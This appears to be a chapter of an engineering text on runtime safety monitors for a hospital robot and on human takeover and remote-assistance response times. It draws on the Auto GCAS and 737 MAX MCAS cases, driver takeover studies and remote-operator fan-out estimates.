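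Engineers disagree about whether switching or an optimising filter gives a smoother ride. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, the rapid flipping of control back and forth, which wears out the actuators and jolts passengers. They say optimising filters give smooth commands but need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter in safety filters as a reason to choose Simplex when computing power is scarce. The two sources may be describing different kinds of filter. A filter that does nothing until the system reaches the boundary can flip on and off there, just as a switch does.

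A filter also needs at least one acceptable command to choose from. If somebody steps out 0.9 m ahead of the hospital robot, the margin is −0.24 m, and the formula requires braking at 0.96 m/s², which is more than the designer assumed the brakes could deliver. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), advanced safety systems for automated vehicles typically combine the two methods by filtering small deviations and switching to a separate policy when the filter has no solution. The hospital robot could do the same, with full braking as the separate policy.

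### Overruling a person

The complex controller in a Simplex system can be a person. Sha describes a patient recovering from surgery who can press a button on an infusion pump for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions in advance, yet the pump has to be safe even if the patient keeps pressing. ASTM's standard also allows a person to act as the complex function, whose commands the monitor may reject, or as a recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues give an example of the recovery role, in which a pilot backs up both a learning autopilot and its automatic recovery function and can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls.

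The nurse has both roles. The monitor should stop her from driving the base into an obstacle because a child may be on the other side of the robot from her. But she may also know that the obstacle is only a curtain, or that the robot is blocking a resuscitation team and has to move now.

A slow mode can serve both needs. While the nurse holds down a separate button, the motor electronics limit the base to 0.2 m/s. At that speed the base can stop within 6.5 cm, so the monitor can let her drive it much closer to a wall and still protect against a collision. To push through a curtain, she needs a second, deliberate action that makes the monitor ignore the obstacle but still enforce the speed limit. Full protection returns automatically when she lets go.

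Experiments with human operators give partial support for filtering a person's commands. The user study in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) found that one group of participants preferred to control the robot without assistance, while another preferred assistance combined with a barrier-function filter. Operators who had only the filter had the fewest collisions. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested a related system on a legged robot. The system reduced the operators' effort without bringing the robot closer to obstacles, but the user study found no statistically significant gain in safety. A designer should therefore test whether a filter reduces collisions when the robot's actual users operate it, even if the mathematics is sound.

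### Two aircraft that acted against or without the pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet. A cockpit warning to pull up sounded, and his instructor radioed him three times. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recount the incident and note that the system had entered service less than two years earlier.

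Auto GCAS continually predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and compares it with a terrain map. It starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety margin, would meet the ground, and ends it as soon as the aircraft is clear. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To meet the first two requirements, the system must not start a recovery during landing or refuelling in the air, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

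The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s when the nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The original version used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle, without comparing their readings.

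On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with the electric trim switches on his control column. MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after he released the switches, and it did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

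Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser motor with two switches between the seats. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was wrong while fighting to keep the nose up. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. When the electric power came on again, MCAS restarted.

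| Design choice | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Hospital robot's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Does not act if a supporting subsystem has failed | One sensor, with no comparison | Its own laser scanner, checked against the wheel sensors |
| Authority | One set manoeuvre, which ends when the aircraft is clear | Limited movement each time, but any number of repetitions | May brake the base, but not steer or accelerate it |
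| Human override | Pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off | Pilot could counter each push, but had to cut power to end the cycle | Slow mode while the nurse holds a button |

Boeing made three changes to MCAS, the software that automatically pushes the 737 MAX's nose down, before the US Federal Aviation Administration let the plane fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

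The hospital robot's monitor needs its own scanner because a smear on a shared one could hide an obstacle from both the monitor and the navigation software. A second scanner doesn't help if both miss the same glass door, so the designer should also look for obstacles that neither can detect. If the two sources of data conflict, the robot can brake before the cause is known. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so Auto GCAS must not intervene when its data are unreliable. Braking can still cause harm in some places, such as a lift doorway, where the doors could close on the robot's base.

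### Giving control back

After an intervention, the monitor needs a rule for releasing the robot. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" systems, which return control as soon as the trip condition ends, from "latched" ones, which keep control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS is latched until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Other systems keep control for a fixed time, until they reach a particular position, or until a person has assessed the problem.

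An unlatched monitor would work badly in the hospital robot. Suppose it trips 1.14 m from the obstacle and the floor turns out to be dry, so the base brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 0.8. When the base has slowed to 0.64 m/s, it has about 39 cm left, which is just enough to stop from that speed under the cautious assumptions. The trip condition no longer holds, so the monitor hands control back. If the software still has not detected the obstacle, it accelerates, the monitor trips again, and the robot jerks towards the obstacle in ever smaller steps. A latched monitor would keep braking until the base stopped, 18 cm from the obstacle.

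The return threshold also has to be higher than the trip threshold. If the monitor permits full speed whenever at least 1.14 m is free, it will grant and withdraw permission each time a curtain sways 10 cm around that distance. With a return threshold of 1.6 m, the curtain would have to move 46 cm to cause this. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. The monitor could also wait until the path has been free for two seconds, so that one faulty scan can't release the robot. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) similarly requires its decision module to return control only when the system is both safe and stable.

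The robot must still be able to move away after a stop. If it has stopped 18 cm from a parked bed, the 1.6 m in front of it may stay blocked all day. The monitor should therefore block only movement towards the bed and let the software back the robot away slowly, provided the scanner also covers the area behind it.

Who may reset the monitor depends on why it stopped the robot:

- **An obstacle that has gone:** the monitor can release the base automatically once the return condition holds.
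- **A collision:** someone who can see the robot has to check it first, because a person may be trapped or a vial broken.
- **A fault in the monitor itself:** a technician has to repair and test it, since neither the nurse nor the remote assistant can tell from the outside whether it works.

The navigation software should never be able to reset the monitor. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and a reset command from the software could let them do so. A reset should permit movement but not start it. If the nurse was driving when the monitor intervened, the arbiter should return control of the wheels to her only if she is still holding the joystick. If she has let go, the joystick lock should keep the software from driving off.

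### A monitor that trips too often

Even a very small error rate produces frequent false stops. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports an obstacle, the robot will make about three false stops per shift. The monitor could wait for two reports in a row before braking, which would remove most isolated errors, but the extra tenth of a second would add 12 cm to the stopping distance.

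False alarms threaten safety because people disable the protection in response. In a study of Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its developers therefore tried to make it act later than an alert pilot would. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to define a nuisance recovery as one that begins 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment at which a pull-up would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground.

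The hospital could run a similar test by asking nurses to drive the robot towards a foam block and stop where they normally would. If most stop with 1.5 m to spare, a monitor that trips at 1.14 m will rarely interfere. But if many routinely pass within 80 cm of parked beds, the monitor will stop them several times a day. The remedy is then to lower the robot's speed near beds, because a shorter threshold at the same speed would leave too little room to brake.

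A monitor may also trip repeatedly because the hazards are real. ASTM's 2017 edition suggested treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. If the hospital robot's monitor keeps preventing real collisions, the navigation software has a fault, and the robot should not return to full speed after each trip. The same edition distinguished temporary recoveries, after which the complex function regains control, from terminal ones, which last until the end of the flight. The hospital could let the monitor release the robot automatically after the first two trips in ten minutes but require a person to review the third.

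That reviewer needs a record of each time the monitor trips, with the measured distance, the speed, the command that the monitor blocked and a camera image. The number of trips alone isn't enough to tell faulty software from a dirty scanner. The record should also show whether the nurse tried to counter the monitor. If she keeps pushing the joystick forward after a stop, she may have overlooked something, or the monitor may have detected an obstacle that isn't there. The base can safely stand still while someone finds out which.

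## How long drivers need to take over

A safety monitor reacts in hundredths of a second, but a person who is busy with something else needs seconds to take control. Most measurements of this delay come from drivers of automated cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeover time and found no agreement on a single value for every situation. The times vary with the driver, the traffic, the warning, what the driver was doing beforehand and how the researchers measured them.

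### When the clock starts and stops

Under the standard ISO 21959, takeover time ends when manual driving starts, but researchers disagree about when that is. Some end the measurement at the first visible sign that the driver is ready, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. Others end it at the first conscious control input, which they usually recognise by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal position of more than 10 percent. Liang and colleagues use the first conscious input.

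According to studies that Liang and colleagues cite, the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one traffic situation to another. An experimenter who times only the hands may therefore miss the extra seconds drivers need when a scene is confusing.

The starting point for measuring takeover time varies too. Some cars in these experiments give no request, so timing starts when a hazard appears. A designer who wants to know how quickly people answer a request should exclude those results.

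### The measured times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, covering 129 experiments and 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Each experiment had one or more conditions, such as drivers holding a phone and drivers with free hands. Mean takeover times in the 520 conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Individual times varied more, because each mean combines quick and slow drivers.

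The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds mostly reflects emergencies. In 295 of the 520 conditions, a collision was no more than 8 seconds away or the experimenters had told the drivers to react as fast as possible. Those conditions averaged 2.25 seconds, while the 83 conditions with low urgency averaged 3.95 seconds. The longest mean time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had little reason to hurry.

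Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the automation, and took control when the car prompted them. The prompts came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds during motorway driving at 70 mph, so the drivers could expect one soon. Their takeover times still ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

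Road tests have produced shorter times. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers normally employ trained test drivers who watch the road as their job, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast a commuter who was reading would take over.

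At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second, so small differences in time become long distances:

| Evidence | Takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Road tests, fastest manufacturer's mean | 0.83 s | 30 m |
| 129 experiments, average of the condition means | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| Road tests, slowest manufacturer's mean | 3.10 s | 112 m |
| 129 experiments, slowest condition mean | 19.79 s | 715 m |
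| Simulator without time pressure, slowest driver | 25.7 s | 928 m |

At 1.2 m/s, the hospital robot would travel 3.3 m in 2.72 seconds and 31 m, the length of a ward, in 25.7 seconds. A car travels almost a kilometre in the longer of these delays.

### Why an average hides the slow drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond within a few seconds but some take much longer. These slow drivers raise the mean above the median, the time within which half the drivers respond. From 14 experiments that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the mean is typically about 12 percent higher than the median.

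The shape of the distribution of takeover times matters most when estimating how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who were reading took over in 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. The table compares two estimates for the slowest drivers based on these figures, one assuming a symmetrical bell curve and the other a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape.

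| Share of drivers who need longer | Bell curve | Lognormal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 6.6 s | 7.0 s |
| 1 in 100 | 7.8 s | 9.6 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1 s | 13.8 s |

The two estimates almost agree for 1 driver in 20 but differ by more than 4 seconds for 1 in 1,000. Neither is a measurement, and an experiment with a few dozen people has too few slow responses to show which curve is right. The real distribution could have an even longer tail.

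Takeover times also vary more in conditions where drivers are slower on average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time. A new task that adds a second to the average will therefore probably add more than a second to the slowest takeovers.

The published averages also leave out some of the most important cases, the drivers who never take over. If 19 of 20 participants take over in 3 seconds on average and the last one keeps playing a game until the simulated car crashes, the published mean is still 3 seconds, because the last participant has no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues report that this sometimes happened in the experiments they reviewed. They add that crashes may come from extremely rare delays, such as when a driver is asleep, and that their analysis is unsuitable for deciding how much time is safe.

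### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues estimated each factor's effect in two ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates a single factor but leaves only a few experiments for each comparison. They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time as a sum of effects, so each factor multiplies the takeover time itself.

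In the model's baseline case, the driver of a car at SAE level 3 or above is looking at a hands-free task and has no other road users to consider. The situation is urgent, and the takeover request includes a sound. The model predicts a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for this case. The right-hand column gives the prediction when one condition changes.

| Change | Difference within experiments | Model's prediction, instead of 2.15 s |
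|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low urgency | +1.35 s | 3.43 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 2.71 s |
| Request without sound | +1.41 s* | 2.66 s |
| Other road users to consider | +0.49 s* | 2.58 s |
| No visual task | −0.29 s | 1.95 s |
| Level 2, so the driver should be watching the road | – | 1.62 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | – |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s* | – |

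*Five or fewer experiments. The figure for a request without sound compares a purely visual request with an audible one.

The effects multiply, so takeover time rises quickly when several apply at once. For a driver with a handheld device, in traffic and with no urgency, the model gives 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59, or about 5.2 seconds.

Drivers tend to take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. When nothing urgent is happening, a driver may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so a longer takeover time may mean a better takeover. For this reason, researchers at the University of Southampton object to using results from emergencies to plan routine handovers. They warn that giving only seven seconds' notice could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake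 hard unnecessarily.

**Handheld devices.** A driver holding a tablet has to put it down before reaching for the wheel. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request, and a louder alarm cannot shorten that movement. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever the car might make an urgent request, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

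**Visual and mental tasks.** Looking at a screen delays drivers slightly even when their hands are free. Liang and colleagues conclude that mentally demanding tasks also tend to lengthen takeover time, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect. The time to a driver's first input may be a poor measure of mental load, since a distracted driver can brake promptly and still misjudge the situation.

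In a 2016 experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. They presumably spent the extra time checking whether the next lane was free. According to Zhang and colleagues, not every experiment has found such an effect.

**Type of alert.** A driver looking at a phone can overlook a warning light, but will probably hear a tone or feel the seat vibrate. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the 1.41 seconds in the table is based on very few experiments and a 2019 experiment in Liang and colleagues' review found much smaller differences. In that experiment, drivers watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds after a visual request, 2.23 after a sound and 2.18 after a vibration. Combining all three signals reduced the average to 1.95 seconds.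 Once a driver can notice the request, refining the signal further seems to save little time.

**Practice.** Drivers took over about a second faster the second time in an experiment than the first. Of the 129 experiments, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, and this repetition tends to shorten the published times. Someone whose car makes its first takeover request after months of uneventful driving would probably take longer to respond than these averages.

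**Age.** Studies disagree on whether older drivers take longer to take over. In a 2018 experiment on drivers who were reading, the older group took 4.33 seconds on average and the younger group 3.61. The 2016 experiment on traffic found no significant difference between age groups. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect across six experiments, several of which compared people in their twenties with people of about seventy. They suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by responding to the request without delay or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Few results exist for drivers over 80, so a designer cannot assume that age never matters.

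Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors and sort them by whether they change the difficulty of the takeover or the driver's ability to manage it. Many of the factors occur together. A driver who is holding a phone is usually also looking at it, and drivers face complicated decisions mostly in urgent scenarios. Comparing two experiments with different averages therefore rarely shows which factor caused the difference.

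### Drivers who are tired or asleep

Liang and colleagues separate drowsiness, a strong tendency to fall asleep, from fatigue, which can also come from hard mental work or from long, boring supervision. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Either can reduce the driver's mental capacity to work out what is happening on the road.

Zhang and colleagues could not analyse how drowsiness affects takeover time because many papers did not record drowsiness. In their closest result, drivers whose eyes were closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers without another task. That result is based on five or fewer experiments.

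A sleeping driver, unlike one who has only closed his eyes, first has to wake up, then remember where he is and shake off the grogginess. It would therefore be a mistake to let drivers sleep on the assumption that this adds only 1.19 seconds to an alert driver's takeover time. Until there are better data, designers should assume that a sleeping driver may not respond at all.

### Hands return before understanding does

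A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. The takeover time doesn't show whether the driver's first input was sensible. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or mental strain responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Earlier research cited in *Getting the driver back into the loop* suggests that drivers in simple traffic can stabilise the car when they have a few seconds for the transfer. Tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes, benefit from a longer handover. In the hospital, the nurse may manage to drive straight soon after she grips the joystick, but she may need longer to work out why the robot stopped and which side of the obstacle is safe.

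After a takeover request, drivers often alternate between their previous task and driving before they switch fully. Ch, Mills and colleagues observed this in many of the 19 people they studied in a simulator, and found that the time available for the transfer influenced it. A driver might steer, finish typing a sentence, and only then give the road full attention. A system that treats the first turn of the wheel as proof that the driver is ready would hand over control before the driver has finished switching.

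Automation may also affect how people drive afterwards. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports that simulator studies have found slower responses, poorer control and more aggressive evasive manoeuvres after a period of automated driving. The effects seemed to be worse after longer periods. A driver who has regained control may therefore be less capable than one who was driving all along.

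Researchers do not agree on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature. A popular one is the minimum time-to-collision, the shortest time in which two vehicles would have collided if both had kept their speed. A higher minimum means the car kept further from a crash. But a driver can raise it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. Liang and colleagues recommend combining measures of the car's movement with drivers' own reports of workload and comfort.

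### Thousands of takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies takeovers recorded during everyday driving. Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and the 10 seconds after the assistance disengages, and combines video of the road with records of the car's movement and the driver's inputs. About two-thirds of the clips come from cars with the manufacturer's own assistance, and the rest from cars controlled by the openpilot software.

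These are level 2 cars, whose drivers usually take over without being asked. The dataset therefore cannot provide a takeover time, because there is no request to measure it from.

About 60 percent of the clips show drivers turning, changing lanes or stopping at a traffic light or stop sign, not responding to a failure of the assistance. Wang and Zhou removed these and a few unclear cases. This left 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. The sorting involved some judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals for 79.4 percent of them.

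In 65.6 percent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the assistance off, so the order of events partly reflects how the software works. Even so, the moment of disengagement in such logs is not the moment when the driver decided to intervene.

The danger often kept growing after the driver took control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

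These figures do not show that 78.5 percent of the drivers reacted badly. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then time-to-collision changes at the rate

−1 + s × b / c².

Suppose a car is 30 m behind another and gaining on it at 5 m/s, so the time-to-collision is 6 seconds. At that moment, the time-to-collision rises only if b exceeds 0.83 m/s², although half that braking is enough to avoid a crash. A driver who reduces the closing speed by a steady 0.6 m/s² stops gaining 9 m behind the other car. But the time-to-collision first drops to 5.5 seconds, so this safe takeover would count towards the 78.5 percent.

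Other results in the dataset are more worrying. Wang and Zhou estimate that in about a quarter of the closing cases, the conflict was unresolved after five seconds, meaning the car was still gaining and its time-to-collision had not returned to its earlier level. They also reviewed 749 takeovers chosen for low safety margins, unusual movements or strong reactions. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. Time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover in 40 percent of those 323 cases, and 17 percent involved braking harder than 5 m/s².

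In 97 of the rapid approaches, the recorded data about the vehicle ahead did not match the video. The vehicle was missing from the data, appeared late or was in the wrong place. It is unclear from the recordings whether a sensor, the tracking software or the logging was at fault. If the assistance system used the same faulty data, it could not have warned the driver in time, and the driver's attention would have been the only protection.

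Wang and Zhou also asked what prompts drivers to step in. They fitted a model to how people followed the car ahead after taking over, and used it to calculate how a human would have driven just before. Drivers were more likely to disengage the assistance when it closed the gap faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted a human would. This fits the idea that people take over when the car brakes later than they would, but adding the comparison to a model that already included speed and closing rate improved its predictions only slightly.

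The study cannot show whether the takeovers made driving safer, because nobody knows what would have happened if the drivers had left the assistance on. But it gives a reason to keep automatic emergency braking and similar protection active during the seconds after a takeover, when the driver is in control but the gap may still be shrinking.

### What simulators, test tracks and road logs can show

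Researchers can use a simulator to repeat the same emergency with dozens of people and change one detail at a time, so it is good for testing whether a handheld phone slows drivers down. It is less reliable for measuring exactly how many seconds drivers need to take over. Participants may react more slowly than they would on the road because they know they cannot be hurt, or faster because they know they are being watched and expect something to happen.

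Simulator quality may also affect the results. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) compared 36 papers and found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality. The two results are compatible because Soares and colleagues grouped experiments by their overall design, so the lack of another task may explain the difference better than the simulator does.

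Test tracks offer a real car and real forces, but only a few people can take part and the hazards have to be harmless. Because nobody knew how far simulator findings on the after-effects of automation applied to real driving, Pipkorn and colleagues ran a test-track study of a road-work zone with 17 participants. Studies this small can reveal a common problem but not the one driver in a thousand who responds very late.

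Road logs show how people behave in events that no experimenter planned. But researchers cannot control those events, and the logs may not record what the driver was looking at or thinking, so differences between sources are hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues compare the manufacturers' average of 1.14 seconds with the 2.72 seconds from the mostly simulated experiments and conclude that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results. The drivers, their tasks and their training probably differed too, so the gap does not measure the effect of the simulator alone.

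### From the driver's seat to the hospital corridor

Drivers' takeover times are the finding least likely to carry over to other robots. A driver is already sitting at the wheel, faces the direction of travel and has driven for years. The nurse may be 5 m away with her back to the robot. Walking to the joystick at 1.2 m/s would take her about 4 seconds, longer than the average takeover time in the 129 experiments. A remote assistant doesn't have to walk but faces other delays.

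The reasons people are slow should carry over better. A nurse holding a basin has the same problem as a driver holding a tablet, and she may also need to find a clean surface for the basin. If she is looking at a patient, she is more likely to notice a tone than a light. Her takeover times will probably also be right-skewed, since an ordinary request may coincide with a spilled drink, a phone call or an emergency in the next room.

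Urgency may work differently for the hospital robot because it can stop while it waits for a response, whereas a car on a motorway keeps moving. Once the robot has stopped, nurses have little reason to hurry and may take several minutes to answer a request that a driver would answer in 5 seconds. They might be able to respond faster, so their response times to a stopped robot would not show how quickly they could take over a moving one.

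Practice could matter even more than it does in cars. If the robot calls for a nurse once a day on a ward with thirty nurses, each nurse takes over about once a month. A test in which the same nurse steers the robot ten times in an afternoon would mostly measure how she performs with more practice than she gets at work. Her first attempt is the most realistic, and the designer should report it separately from the other nine.

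## How long a remote assistant needs to respond

The hospital's remote assistant can help without walking to the robot, but first has to work out from a screen where the robot is and why it has stopped. The assistant may also be busy with another robot when the request arrives. The whole exchange can take far longer than the 2.72 seconds that Liang and colleagues report as the average takeover time for drivers. Network delay accounts for very little of the extra time.

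### From the request to the answer

Suppose the robot stops at a dark patch on the floor and asks whether it is a puddle. With invented times, the case might go like this:

| Step | Time | Does the robot wait? | Is the assistant busy with this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and pictures reach the control room | 0.2 s | Yes | No |
| An assistant becomes free | 7 s | Yes | No |
| The assistant opens the case | 10 s | Yes | Yes |
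| The assistant works out what the pictures show | 50 s | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant decides | 20 s | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant enters the answer | 10 s | Yes | Yes |
| The answer reaches the robot | 0.2 s | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant watches the robot pass the patch and closes the case | 30 s | No | Yes |

The robot stands still for about 97 seconds, and the assistant spends 120 seconds on the case. A designer needs the first figure to set the time budget and the second to work out how many assistants to employ. Halving the network delay would save only 0.2 seconds, so the designer should try to reduce the 50 seconds first.

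Experts who took part in the study *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a similar sequence for a remote driver. The operator receives a notification, assesses the situation, sends commands, guides the vehicle back to a safe state and asks it to drive itself again. The operator then keeps watching the moving vehicle until the two disconnect.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich divide the person's effort into choosing a robot, acquiring context, planning, and expressing the plan as commands. They think acquiring context is probably the biggest limit on how many robots one person can handle.

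### Network delay

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven automated vehicle developers for the average and longest time a request waits before a person starts to handle it. The companies that gave numbers mostly gave network delays, which are much shorter than this wait. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, gave no number and replied that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request.

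Waymo's letter to the senator reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The average time from a request to the delivery of advice, including the remote assistant's work, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo doesn't say how many seconds, or how long the slowest answers take.

The table adds figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that is critical of the industry. Aurora and Tesla did not disclose delay figures.

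| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

May Mobility's worst-case transmission delay is more than three times its typical delay, so a designer who plans for the typical figure will allow too little time when the network is busy.

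How much the delay matters depends on whether the remote person is driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, the car covers 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. The delays in both directions add up, because the car keeps moving while the picture travels to the remote driver and while the command travels back.

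A remote assistant's picture goes out of date mainly while the assistant is thinking. In the example of the dark patch, the robot's first picture is about 97 seconds old when the answer arrives. Somebody may have parked a trolley on the patch by then, so the robot has to check the path with its own sensors before it moves. Zoox and Waymo told the senator that their cars check advice this way, although a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

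### Understanding a scene from a screen

Olsen and Goodrich explain why a person needs time to understand a robot's situation. A front camera shows only what is ahead, so the person has to remember or look up what is beside and behind the robot. If the control room looks after several types of robot, the person also has to recall what this type can do. Software that assigns the next case saves the time spent choosing, but may make the case harder to understand because the person doesn't know why the software picked that robot.

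Experiments on remote driving don't always measure how long a remote assistant needs to respond. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) had 18 people drive a full-size vehicle remotely around a course with different displays. It measured lap time, collisions, distance from a stop line, parking accuracy and deviation from a reference path. Participants first had unlimited time to get used to the vehicle and the course. This practice makes the displays easier to compare, but it removes the difficulty an assistant faces when a corridor is unfamiliar.

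Motional evaluates its control room staff partly on how long they take to connect to a car and resolve its request, and Waymo measures its staff's correctness and handling time. Neither company's letter gives the results.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives figures for a different kind of help, in which a person steps in while a robot practises handling objects. On a task with a test tube, the person was needed for 42 seconds in about 23 minutes of operation. On three other tasks, the total was between 21 and 45 seconds in 17 to 41 minutes. The helper worked with only one robot and didn't have to switch between several.

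### How many robots one person can look after

Olsen and Goodrich propose a quick estimate. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then has to spend on it. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

While the first robot works by itself for one neglect time, the person can attend to other robots, each for one interaction time. The total number of robots the person can handle is therefore the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus 1 for the first robot.

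Suppose a company supports 300 hospital robots from one control room. Each robot works for 120 minutes between requests, and a person takes 2 minutes to handle each request. The formula gives 120/2 + 1 = 61 robots per person, so the company seems to need 300/61 = 4.9 people, and it hires five.

Five people can't keep up. If each robot sends one request every two hours, the fleet sends 150 an hour, which take 300 minutes of work, or exactly five people's time. (The formula gives slightly less because it counts the two hours from the end of the last case instead of from the last request.) Five people would manage only if every request arrived just as somebody finished another case. Requests arrive irregularly, so the team is sometimes idle and has no spare time to make up for the lost minutes when several requests arrive together.

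If requests continue at this rate, the queue grows without limit. In a real fleet, waiting robots don't send new requests, so the queue would stop growing once enough robots were standing still.

A worse design can also have a higher fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A hospital robot that drove at half speed would look easier to supervise but deliver fewer samples.

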